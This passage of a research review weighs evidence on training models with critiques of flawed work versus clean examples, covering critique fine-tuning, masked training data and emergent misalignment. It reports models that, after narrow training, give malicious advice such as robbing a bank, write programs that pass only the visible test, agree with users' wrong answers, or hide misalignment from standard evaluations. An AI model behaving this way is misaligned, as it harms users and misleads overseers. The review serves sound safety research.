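The trial shows little sign that beginners copied the errors. Students who watched mostly faulty videos alone scored about the same as those who watched clean ones. But both this trial and the robot experiment report overall scores, not whether students repeated the errors they had seen. Some students could have copied an error while others learned to avoid it, and the average would hide both effects.

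The next table places the main skills experiments in the four-way comparison. Most of the flawed material also included some good performances.

| Skill | Flawed, no commentary | Flawed, with commentary | Clean, no commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central line | Mixed videos | Mixed videos, with trainees' assessments confirmed or corrected | Expert videos |
| Ring on a wire | Novice video, or novice then expert | None | Expert video |
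| Assertive communication | Good and bad scenes | None | Good scenes |
| Listening and resolving issues | Bad scene, then good scene | None | Two good scenes |
| Stitching | Mostly faulty videos | The same videos, discussed with or without a surgeon | Expert videos |

None of the five experiments had a group that received commentary on clean performances, so the students in Montreal might have learned just as much by discussing eight videos of good stitching. Fifteen more students, given the expert videos and the same forum, would have been enough for a first test.

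### Learning to spot mistakes

Doing a task well and judging it well are different skills, and clean examples may be especially useful for learning to judge. In *Can residents detect errors in technique while observing central line insertions?*, surgical residents who had watched a video of correct technique were better at identifying errors than residents who had not. The study did not test whether a video of criticised mistakes would have worked better.

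Guérard-Poirier and colleagues also asked students to assess videos before and after the three days. On the overall rating scale, students who had watched only clean videos rose from 18.3 to 26.4 points, while the other groups finished between 17.2 and 18.5. The researchers attribute this to the clean group having easier videos to assess, but they also describe every group assessing the same eight test videos, most of them faulty. If that description is correct, the students who saw only good stitching became the best at recognising bad stitching, although they were no better at stitching themselves than students who had watched the faulty videos alone. A course for new supervisors or moot judges should probably include good performances too, since a reviewer has to know what a bad one lacks.

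## Do models learn more from criticised mistakes than from clean examples?

The students in Montreal who became best at recognising bad stitching were no better at stitching. Language models seem to transfer more from judging work to doing it. In several experiments since 2025, models trained to criticise flawed answers gave better answers than models trained to imitate good ones, even though the tests didn't involve criticism. The advantage varies widely, and in some settings it disappears or reverses. The critics in these experiments were also language models, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to comments from human supervisors.

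### Three training objectives

Take the counselling example again. Let x be the conversation up to the client's remark about his post, y the premature reassurance, c the supervisor's critique and z the correction. A developer could train the actor model in any of these ways:

| Objective | Context | Target text |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a good answer | The conversation | "I'm sorry about your mother. What do you think might be in those letters?" |
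| Produce the critique | The conversation and the reassurance | "The counsellor comforts the client before finding out what he fears…" |
| Produce the critique and the correction | The conversation and the reassurance | The critique, followed by "I'm sorry about your mother. What do you think might be in those letters?" |

For a single example, training reduces one of these quantities:

- imitation: −log p(z | x)
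- critique: −log p(c | x, y)
- critique and correction: −log p(c, z | x, y)

The reassurance y never appears to the left of the conditioning bar, so none of the three objectives directly trains the model to say it. In use, the model receives only x and has to reply to the client, which is what imitation trains it to do. The critique objective never trains the model to reply to a client, so it is surprising that it should help.

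### Critique Fine-Tuning

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) compared training models to critique answers with training them to imitate answers, mostly on mathematics. They started from WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from educational and quiz websites. Language models had tidied up the answers, but many were wrong. The researchers then had GPT-4o critique the answers to 50,000 of the questions.

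For comparison, Wang and colleagues built three sets of 50,000 answers to imitate. One contained the original answers, another contained original answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and the third contained answers that GPT-4o wrote. They trained three models with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on each set. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

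| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Imitate the original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Imitate answers judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Imitate GPT-4o's answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Produce GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Gain over the best imitation set | 3.5 | 10.4 | 6.7 |

Critiques tend to be longer than answers, but the extra text explains at most a small part of the gain. When Wang and colleagues used only critiques about as long as ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2, compared with 50.4 when it was trained to imitate GPT-4o.

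A weaker teacher reduced the benefit. The same model scored 52.0 when trained on critiques from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. That is far above the 40.4 it scored when trained to imitate answers judged correct, but only slightly above the 50.4 from imitating GPT-4o. The fairest comparison would be with imitating GPT-4o-mini's own answers.

The advantage of training a model to criticise answers rather than copy them is also smaller when the original answers are better. It was 22 points on WebInstruct and 5.9 points on NuminaMath, a cleaner collection.

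GPT-4o judged about 56% of the criticised answers to be correct, so the experiment does not test learning from mistakes alone. It shows that training on commentary about a mixture of good and bad answers beat training on good answers without commentary. Training one model only on critiques of wrong answers and another only on critiques of right ones would show which kind of critique accounted for the improvement.

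It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the criticism itself. A critique that checks a mathematical answer step by step may contain much of the correct solution, so the model could be learning from that solution. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of the critiques and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%, including missed errors and objections to correct steps. The method evidently works despite some bad criticism, at least in mathematics.

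### Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separated the critique from the correction. They trained AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many turns by using tools or talking to a user. Some tasks came from τ²-Bench, where the agent serves airline and retail customers under a written company policy. The others came from WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that meets a request.

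Their method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), works as follows:

1. The student model attempts each training task 16 times.
2. A larger or equal model, acting as the expert, reviews every turn. If an action is wrong, the expert writes a critique and a corrected action.
3. For a correct turn, the training example has the conversation so far as context and the student's own action as target text. These examples count for a tenth of the normal weight.
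4. For a wrong turn, the context also includes the wrong action and a fixed message saying that it was a mistake. The target text is the critique followed by the corrected action.
5. After training, the student works alone, without a coach or any request to criticise itself.

The critiques are short. In the customer-service tasks, the expert is instructed to write one sentence in the first person, such as "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation".

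Step 3 matters because leaving out the correct turns lowered one student's success rate on the customer-service tasks from 60.3% to 53.2%, probably because most turns in a conversation are ordinary and need no correction. Giving the correct turns half the normal weight also hurt performance, since the student then spent too much of its training repeating what it already did.

Zeng and colleagues compared several versions, all using the same attempts and expert comments. The table shows the average success rate across eight combinations of student and task environment.

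| Version | Context for a wrong turn | Target text | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | None | None | 42.8% |
| Action distillation | Conversation so far | Corrected action | 51.2% |
| Correction only | Conversation, wrong action and message | Corrected action | 52.5% |
| Critique only | Conversation, wrong action and message | Critique | 57.4% |
| Full CAFT | Conversation, wrong action and message | Critique, then corrected action | 59.5% |

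Full CAFT beat action distillation by 8.4 points on average. Both versions teach the corrected action, so the comparison meets the condition that every group should see the correction. The gain splits into what the critique adds and what the visible mistake adds. Before rounding,

8.35 = 7.05 + 1.30.

Adding the critique to the target text accounts for 7.05 points and keeping the mistake in the context for 1.30. The critique alone also scored higher than the correction alone in all eight combinations, by an average of 5.0 points.

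These averages depend heavily on one combination of model and benchmark. On WebShop, CAFT raised the success rate of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, a four-billion-parameter student, by 27 points over action distillation. Without that result, the average gain falls from 8.4 to 5.6 points, and the advantage of critique over correction falls from 5.0 to 3.1. The direction is consistent, but a developer shouldn't count on a gain of 8 points.

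This is the best evidence so far that models learn more when a mistake is explained as well as corrected. It doesn't show whether explaining a good action would help as much. Some of the material needed to test that already exists, because the expert's instructions for the customer-service tasks also require a sentence on why each important correct step was right. CAFT trains on the correct action but leaves that sentence out.

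### What the critic knows

The expert in CAFT had information that the student never saw, which Zeng and colleagues call privileged information. For the customer-service tasks, this included the reference actions, the grading criteria and the customer's hidden circumstances. Zeng and colleagues removed this information and, separately, replaced their detailed reviewing instructions with brief ones. The table shows the trained students' success rates on the customer-service tasks, with action distillation in the last row for comparison.

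| What the expert received | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged information, detailed instructions | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| Privileged information, brief instructions | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Detailed instructions only | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Brief instructions only | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |
| Privileged information, but student learns only corrected actions | 35.9% | 49.7% | 52.1% |

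Withholding the privileged information from an expert with detailed instructions lowered success by 7.5 points on average. Both Gemma students did worse with critiques and corrections from an uninformed expert than with an informed expert's corrections alone. Critiques are therefore only worth collecting from experts who know enough about the case.

Human reviewers don't have an answer key, but they can read the case file and see what happened next. The surgeons who reviewed videos of kidney operations had no details of the patient or tumour, so they were closer to Zeng and colleagues' uninformed expert. A developer who pays for critique should probably spend some of the money on giving reviewers the background.

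Extra knowledge can also produce unfair criticism. Suppose a supervisor knows from a later session that the client's unopened letters were about debt. The comment "you should have asked about money" would train a model to act on something the counsellor could not have known. Zeng and colleagues guarded against this on WebShop by telling the expert to justify every comment from what the student could see on screen. Human reviewers would need a similar rule.

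Zeng and colleagues also ran a test in which the expert could step in and replace any action it considered wrong. On WebShop, students trained with CAFT needed about 3 corrections per attempt, compared with about 5 for untrained students. But even with this help, the trained students completed only 68% to 75% of the purchases, while the untrained students completed 80% or 81%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the errors the expert didn't catch had become more damaging. On the customer-service tasks, the trained students needed less of the expert's help and did better with it than the untrained students did. The WebShop result suggests a risk in using the same critic to train a model and then to check it, because the mistakes that remain may be the ones that critic misses.

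### Clean demonstrations from an expert

Action distillation corrects single steps in the student's own attempts. The more familiar kind of clean example is a whole performance by an expert, and here critiques don't always win. Zeng and colleagues trained students to imitate the expert's complete attempts, and also tried an equal mixture of these attempts and CAFT data. On the customer-service tasks, the results were as follows:

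| Student | Expert's complete attempts | CAFT | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50.4% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 53.8% | 52.1% | 60.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 53.3% | 60.3% | 56.0% |

Two of the three student models did better when trained on clean performances than on critiques, and better still when trained on a mixture of both. The third, Nemotron, did best with critiques alone, and every mixture that Zeng and colleagues tried lowered its score.

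On WebShop, students trained on the expert's attempts completed only 15% to 19% of purchases, fewer than before training, although the expert completed 53.1%. They had learned to keep searching as the expert did but not when to stop, so they ran out of turns without buying anything. CAFT students completed 59% to 65%. A drop this large may depend on the particular demonstrations or training settings, so it is weak evidence against clean examples in general. It does show that an expert's attempts can be poor training material if students copy the actions without learning the decisions behind them.

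Wang and colleagues found that mixing had the opposite effect. Their best model scored 57.1 after training on critiques alone, 54.8 when they added 50,000 good solutions and 51.6 when they trained on the good solutions afterwards. Because the results are inconsistent, a developer has to test the mixture on the intended task.

Critiques may also prepare a model better for further training. Zeng and colleagues gave three versions of Nemotron the same reinforcement learning on the customer-service tasks. The version first trained with CAFT finished about 5 points ahead of the other two on new tasks. The version first trained on expert demonstrations earned more reward during reinforcement learning than the untrained version, but did no better on new tasks. This was a single case study with one model.

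### Feedback-conditional policies

The methods above keep the flawed answer out of the target text, but *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes it. The model reads a question x and the feedback c that an answer y received, and learns to produce that answer, whether good or bad, by reducing −log p(y | x, c). In use, the developer supplies praise as the feedback, and the model produces the kind of answer that tends to earn it. Luo and colleagues call this a *feedback-conditional policy*.

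The method relies on Bayes' rule. If p₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and p(c | x, y) is the probability that this answer receives feedback c, the trained model should give y with a probability proportional to

p₀(y | x) · p(c | x, y).

Suppose a counselling model reassures the client 80% of the time and explores the fear 20% of the time. A supervisor comments "you found out what he was afraid of" on 90% of the exploring replies and, by mistake, on 5% of the reassuring ones. If the developer gives the model that comment, the share of exploring replies should rise to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 82%. This method uses both kinds of reply without anyone having to sort them first.

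Luo and colleagues tried this on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, using one right and one wrong answer per problem and feedback from GPT-5-nano. The average score rose from 27.0 to 28.8, while imitating only the correct answers did slightly better, at 30.4. In a second stage, the model answered new problems with praise as its context, received fresh feedback on its answers and trained on them again. Its score rose to 38.7, about the same as the 38.4 from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano. These results don't show that criticised mistakes teach more than good answers, so the method's main attraction is that it saves the work of filtering and scoring.

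When Luo and colleagues gave the trained model harsh criticism instead of praise, its accuracy on one benchmark dropped from 68.5% to 17.1%, far below the untrained model's 63.8%. The model had learned to produce flawed answers as well as good ones, and only the feedback in its context separated the two.

Luo and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano write feedback in the style of either a professional reviewer or an ordinary user. The trained model scored 35.3 with the professional style and 32.8 with the user style. The vaguer comments still gave most of the gain, which is encouraging for anyone with an archive of rough comments. When feedback praised brevity, as comments from coaches and moot judges often do, the model's answers became shorter and shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers filtered out such comments.

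### Adding critiques to reinforcement learning

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds critiques to ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. In the first, the model revises its answer after reading a critique, then trains to give the revised answer directly from the question. In the second, the model also trains to predict the critique. The model had eight billion parameters, and a much larger one wrote the critiques.

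| Test | Rewards only | Rewards and revised answers | Rewards and predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Short stories (LitBench, out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Varied writing (WritingBench, out of 10) | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Training models to predict critiques worked better for puzzles and this mathematics test, while training them on revised answers worked better for writing. Counselling and advocacy are probably more like writing than like logic puzzles, so corrections may deserve more weight there than the CAFT results suggest. But language models judged the writing, and a model trained on AI criticism may only have learned to produce text that such judges rate highly.

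The content of the critique also mattered. The revised-answer method did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a one-sentence verdict only on whether the answer was correct.

Their explanation starts from how rarely a weak model succeeds. If it succeeds in a fraction ε of its attempts, it needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to get a useful signal from rewards. The untrained learner solved 5.8% of the logic puzzles, or about one in 17. A system that rewards only success scores the other 16 attempts identically, but each can receive a different critique. This explains why the model learns quickly better than it explains why learning to criticise improves how it acts. Tayal and colleagues point out that there is no formal theory yet of when written feedback makes a model learn faster or better.

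Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, tested whether a model gets better at a task by learning to critique its own attempts. The model attempted a programming task, wrote an explanation of what had gone well or badly, and trained only on the explanation, with the attempt as context. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 48.0% after 40 updates.

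Light and colleagues also checked which of the model's earlier steps became more likely after training. After training on explanations, 32% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect ones became more likely. With GRPO, the figures were 44% and 45%. Training on explanations therefore seems to have favoured good steps over bad ones, even though no step was a training target. Another language model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which steps were correct, so the percentages depend on its judgement. Light and colleagues suspect that learning to predict an explanation changes how the model represents the actions described in it, which then affects how the model acts.

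The programming model needed neither a teacher nor information about whether its solution had passed the final tests. This seems to conflict with the importance of privileged information in CAFT. The likely reason for the difference is that a programmer can run tests and read error messages during the attempt, while a counsellor can't.

### Failed replications

Luo and colleagues also tried Critique Fine-Tuning on their own feedback. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had gained the most in Wang and colleagues' experiment, fell from 27.0 to 9.1. Wenhu Chen is an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the drop. Luo and colleagues attribute it to the feedback, which was brief and general. A typical comment might call an answer clear and correct, or its reasoning incoherent, without mentioning any step.

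CAFT's one-sentence critiques worked, so brevity alone is probably not the problem. Each identified a particular mistake, while many of GPT-5-nano's comments could have applied to almost any answer. CAFT also kept training the student model on ordinary actions, whereas a model trained only on short verdicts may become less likely to work through a problem.

Training on *Critique Fine-Tuning*'s WebInstruct critiques can also make a model worse. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) tried this with a model that already reasoned at length before answering, and performance fell. The critiques contain only short reasoning, which may have taught the model to reason less. Critiques from a stronger model gave better results. The original gains were in base models that had not been trained to reason at length, so they may not carry over to models that have.

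These failures suggest that comments on recorded practice should identify the specific mistake. "You reassured him before he told you what was in the letters" does this and resembles the critiques in CAFT, while "Good rapport, but work on your pacing" is closer to the feedback that failed. *ExpertAF* reduced each coach's comment to a single sentence, which should be harmless if the sentence still says what the athlete did wrong.

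### Would human critiques of human practice work?

No one appears to have trained an actor model on human experts' critiques of other people's work and compared it with one trained on clean examples. The closest projects trained critics instead, such as the feedback model that Louie and colleagues tested. Xu and colleagues trained their critic on critiques that a model wrote and clinical experts reviewed. Neither project tested whether the trained model had become a better counsellor.

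The existing experiments also mostly use tasks with a checkable result, such as a correct number, a working program or the right purchase. Stories are an exception, as are the plans for AI safety experiments that Ye and Benton trained a model to write, but their expert was again a stronger language model. The student models were small by current standards. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, served as its own expert in CAFT and gained only 2.7 and 1.4 points over action distillation. It is unclear whether the smaller gain came from its size or from the lack of a stronger teacher, but either would concern developers of leading models.

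It may also matter whose mistakes the critique describes. In CAFT, the critiques describe the student's own mistakes, whereas recordings of trainees contain other people's. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no disadvantage in using critiques of answers from another source. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 57.1 after training on critiques of answers from WebInstruct and 55.1 after training on critiques of its own. This may not carry over to counselling, where people's and models' mistakes may be less alike than in mathematics.

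A fixed archive of critiques can't cover the new mistakes a model makes as it improves. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a critic that stopped learning became less useful as the mistakes of the model it critiqued changed. Updating both together raised a small model's average score on four agent benchmarks to 77.9, compared with 70.6 for reinforcement learning without a critic. Light and colleagues found a smaller disadvantage in using old material. Training on a fixed collection of attempts and explanations gave a score of 48.0%, compared with 49.2% for fresh ones, a difference of six problems out of 500. An archive could therefore be useful for a first round of training, and later rounds could use critiques of the model's current mistakes.

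FeedbackESConv, the collection of annotated support conversations, could provide a first test with people's mistakes, since it pairs faulty replies with critiques and better replies. A developer could train one copy of a model on the better replies alone, a second on the better replies with the faulty ones in the context, and a third on the critiques followed by the better replies. A fourth copy could learn from good replies and the annotators' praise, a condition that neither the human experiments nor CAFT included. Experienced counsellors would then rate all four models' replies to new clients without knowing which model wrote them. Supervisors' comments on real trainees would provide a better test, but this one needs no new recordings.

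## Can flawed practice teach a model the flaw?

Training on flawed practice makes a model more likely to repeat the flaw if the flawed act is in the target text, which the model learns to produce. A warning before the act does little to prevent this. The risk looks much smaller when the act appears only in the context, which the model reads but isn't trained to produce, though few experiments have measured this. Developers therefore have to decide, for each sentence of a recording, whether the model should learn to produce it or only read it.

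### One record in two formats

A developer could format the record about the unopened post in either of these ways:

| | Flawed reply in the target text | Flawed reply in the context only |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The conversation up to the client's remark | The conversation, the reply "I'm sorry about your mother. You'll be fine, you're obviously a strong person," and a note that this reply was a mistake |
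| Target text | "Do not say this: 'I'm sorry about your mother. You'll be fine, you're obviously a strong person.'" | "I comforted him before finding out what he feared. Better: 'I'm sorry about your mother. What do you think might be in those letters?'" |

A person would learn much the same from both. For the first format, write x for the conversation, w for the warning and y for the reassurance. The probability that the model writes the warning and then the reassurance is

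p(w, y | x) = p(w | x) · p(y | x, w),

and training raises both factors. Nothing in the training objective penalises the reassurance, so the model learns the warning as the usual introduction to it.

The second format needs a *loss mask*, a list that marks each piece of text with 1 if the model should learn to produce it and 0 if not. Training then reduces

L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 throughout the flawed reply.

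Several recent methods work this way. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks a wrong first answer and trains the model on the critique and revision that follow, which is almost the format a supervisor's record needs. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) gives the model a solution that has already gone wrong and trains it only on the continuation that corrects the error. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), which trains models to fix software, masking the faulty steps in otherwise good demonstrations improved performance by over 2 points.

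### Insecure code with a warning attached

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested the first format on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters. Every training set contained ordinary clean code, and each added a different kind of material about security holes. Enkhbayar then asked the trained models for code that could easily contain these holes, such as database queries and login functions.

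| Material about security holes | Outputs with insecure code | Equivalent out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.7% | 5 |
| Insecure code, presented as correct | 83.3% | 25 |
| Insecure code, with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% | 23 |
| Prose about the holes, without insecure code | 33.3% | 10 |
| Passing references in fiction or news | 23.3% | 7 |
| None, with extra examples of secure code | 10.0% | 3 |

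Enkhbayar doesn't state the number of outputs per condition. All six rates are consistent with 30, but 30 is inconsistent with the report that 12% of outputs in the prose condition contained warning text. If the number was 30, the difference between code with and without warnings is two outputs, and the warning could have lowered the rate by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 14. The experiment shows that a warning doesn't stop a model from learning insecure code, but it doesn't rule out some effect.

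Every output from the model trained with warnings also contained the warning text, so the warnings must have been in the target text. The model had learned to write both the insecure code and the warning. Someone who asks for a login function and receives an insecure one marked "DO NOT USE" still doesn't have a secure one.

The prose condition matters for critique data because a critique is also prose about a fault. The rate doubled from 5 of 30 outputs to 10 of 30, but that increase could easily be chance (p = 0.23). It is still unclear whether describing a fault makes a model more likely to commit it.

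These results don't conflict with the gains from critique training, because those methods kept the flawed answer in the context. The exception is the feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues, which learned to produce flawed answers.

### Do larger models take more notice of labels?

A larger model might understand what a warning is for. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 generated documents supporting a false claim, such as that professionals bake cakes at 450°F. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic text meant to make a language model believe something false. Another version also listed the false parts.

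When asked about these documents, the model easily recognised that they were false. Yet training on them made it believe plausible claims about as much as training on documents without a disclaimer did. The disclaimers weakened belief only in egregious claims, such as a wrong law of gravity. This is discouraging for critique data, since trainees' mistakes are usually plausible.

Slocum and colleagues also compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones accepted false claims at least as readily as the smaller ones. But that comparison didn't involve disclaimers, so it doesn't show whether disclaimers affect larger models more. Believing a false claim also differs from copying a bad act, and current models are more capable than any of those tested.

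A label did work when the training examples were chats and an instruction at the top told the model to *pretend* that the claims were true. The model no longer believed the claims once the instruction was removed. The same instruction on ordinary documents only partly worked. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role. A label may therefore work better if it gives the model a reason to produce the false text than if it only marks the text as false.

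### Does a flaw leak from the context?

With masking, the model isn't trained directly to produce the flawed text, but it may still learn from it. The model uses the same parameters to read and write, so training it to respond to premature reassurance could also change how often it reassures people.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued the original training of OLMo 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on text of which about 5% came from toxic Reddit posts. One version was trained to produce all of the text. Another read the toxic sentences as context but was not trained to produce them. This second version produced much less toxic text, and its internal states were better at distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did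 not improve recognition in this way. The result is encouraging for critic models, which have to recognise faults without committing them.

A model trained without the added posts still produced the least toxic text, so training on flawed material may pass on a little of the flaw. Toxic language is also easier to detect than a counselling error phrased in kind, ordinary words. The studies of masked reasoning and programming errors measured whether models succeeded more often, which doesn't show whether they had picked up any particular fault.

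### Penalising the flawed text

Instead of masking a flawed reply, a developer could train the model to avoid it. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, start from the observation that standard training treats all its data as positive examples. For each piece of unwanted text, their method picks an alternative from the model's own top predictions and reduces

log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺)),

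where s⁻ is the model's score for the unwanted piece and s⁺ its score for the alternative. This pushes the unwanted text down the ranking, and it helped models avoid unsafe and contradictory replies.

Penalties can also affect good text. Both replies to the grieving client begin "I'm sorry about your mother", so penalising the whole flawed reply would discourage a good opening. When Wang, Finlayson and colleagues penalised toxic sentences instead of masking them, the model became worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts.

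Penalising an output can even teach a model to produce it. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on passwords made from 26 possible symbols. Training penalised certain passwords after the word "regular", then taught the model to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse". The remaining 5% were never rewarded. After "reverse", the model still gave each correct symbol in those passwords a probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the 3.8% expected by chance, because it had memorised the passwords while being trained not to produce them. The effect was small and depended on an artificial setup in which Roger froze half of the network during one stage, so it is a minor concern for ordinary critique data.

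### From bad advice to wider misbehaviour

A model trained on flawed practice may copy the flaw and also misbehave in other situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this spread of misbehaviour from narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Making 25% of the health advice wrong was enough to cause misalignment, while 75% of the code had to be insecure.

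Later work confirms that the effect can be large. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to questions outside its training subject 26.8% of the time (360 of 1,344 responses). The rate was 34.5% for training on bad financial advice and 27.3% for bad sports advice.

The OpenAI researchers think that training on bad advice strengthens a character the model already knows from its original training, and that giving bad advice is only part of how this character behaves. It is unclear whether trainees' mistakes would have the same effect. Their sessions are mostly competent and well meant, whereas the artificial datasets contained thousands of deliberately bad answers. But Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, caused some emergent misalignment with data that did not look malicious. They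 trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

A little clean data seems to repair the damage, but ordinary tests can miss what remains. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in the model that the OpenAI researchers had trained on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a similar model 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, after which it passed the standard questions. When they asked for answers in a format resembling the insecure training code, misaligned answers were still about ten times as common, though the rate was only 0.41%.

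Diluting the bad data can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a *fishing* trip were misaligned. A counselling model could likewise behave well in ordinary conversation but badly when the text looks like a trainee's transcript.

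### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* means training a model with an instruction in its context that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving the instruction out when the model is in use. The flawed text stays in the training target, but the instruction already calls for the flaw, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt the behaviour in general. For the counselling example, the instruction might be "Reassure the client before finding out what he fears."

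Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code and other narrow misbehaviour, which greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The models still wrote insecure code and showed the other narrow misbehaviours, probably because the instruction described malice in general.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), used instructions that named the specific fault. In one training set, every program passed the test shown in the task but failed on other inputs, and the added instruction asked for exactly that. The model trained with such an instruction cheated less than one trained without it. With two of the four instructions tested, it even wrote more correct programs than before training.

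The wording of the instruction can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying several instructions on the untrained model and choosing the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. In four of the five cases they examined, this test predicted fairly well which instructions would protect the model.

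The protection also depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions could bring the behaviour back, sometimes even ones that asked for the opposite. They also examined insecure code that users had requested for teaching, which is similar to how a supervision archive would present flawed practice. GPT-4.1 trained on this code gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing class materials. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect. Training on text the model had written itself reduced the problem in some models, but this doesn't help with recordings of people. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) introduced a new word to mark unwanted behaviour, but here too even a negated form of the instruction often brought the behaviour back.

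Masking is therefore the better default for critique data. Inoculation is more useful when the target text must include the flawed act, for example when a developer wants a model to play a trainee so that supervisors can practise.

### Formatting critique data

The evidence supports these rules:

1. **Mask the flawed act.** The field that locates the fault shows where the mask should begin and end.
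2. **Put warnings in the context.** A model that learns to write "Do not say this" also learns to write what comes next.
3. **Avoid repeating the fault in the critique.** The playback step in moot feedback quotes the advocate's mistake, which puts the mistake back into the target text. A critic model can give a line number instead, or the developer can mask the quotation. Copying words already in the context is probably less risky than producing them unprompted, but no experiment here has tested this.
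4. **Train the actor only on passages that an expert has approved.** An uncriticised passage may still be bad, as in moot feedback. FeedbackESConv is safer in this respect because its annotators judged the helpers' replies one by one.
5. **Keep a model that imitates trainees separate from the one that serves clients.** Inoculation reduces the spread of a fault but doesn't reliably contain it.

Mistakes in the mask are easy to make and hard to notice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends building the mask segment by segment along with the text. The program should then check that the mask and the text have the same length, that the mask contains only zeros and ones, and that at least one piece of text remains in the target. An inverted mask, which trains the model on the parts it was meant to exclude, could pass all three checks, so a developer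 should also extract the target text and search it for the flawed act.

### Testing for copied errors

A test for copied errors should count how often the specific fault occurs, because an average quality score can hide it. The test should compare the trained model with the original model and with a second model trained on the same material without the flawed acts. Otherwise, a fault that the original model already had could look like a copied one.

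For the counselling model, the tests might include these prompts:

| Prompt | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A new client hints at a fear in an ordinary chat | The fault in normal use |
| The same conversation, laid out as a trainee's timed transcript | A fault that returns in the training format |
| The same conversation, with a note that an earlier reply was a mistake | A fault triggered by the critique's wording |
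| The same conversation, with "Never reassure a client too early" | A fault triggered by an opposite instruction |
| A request for quick ways to make money, in general and as a counsellor | Wider misbehaviour |

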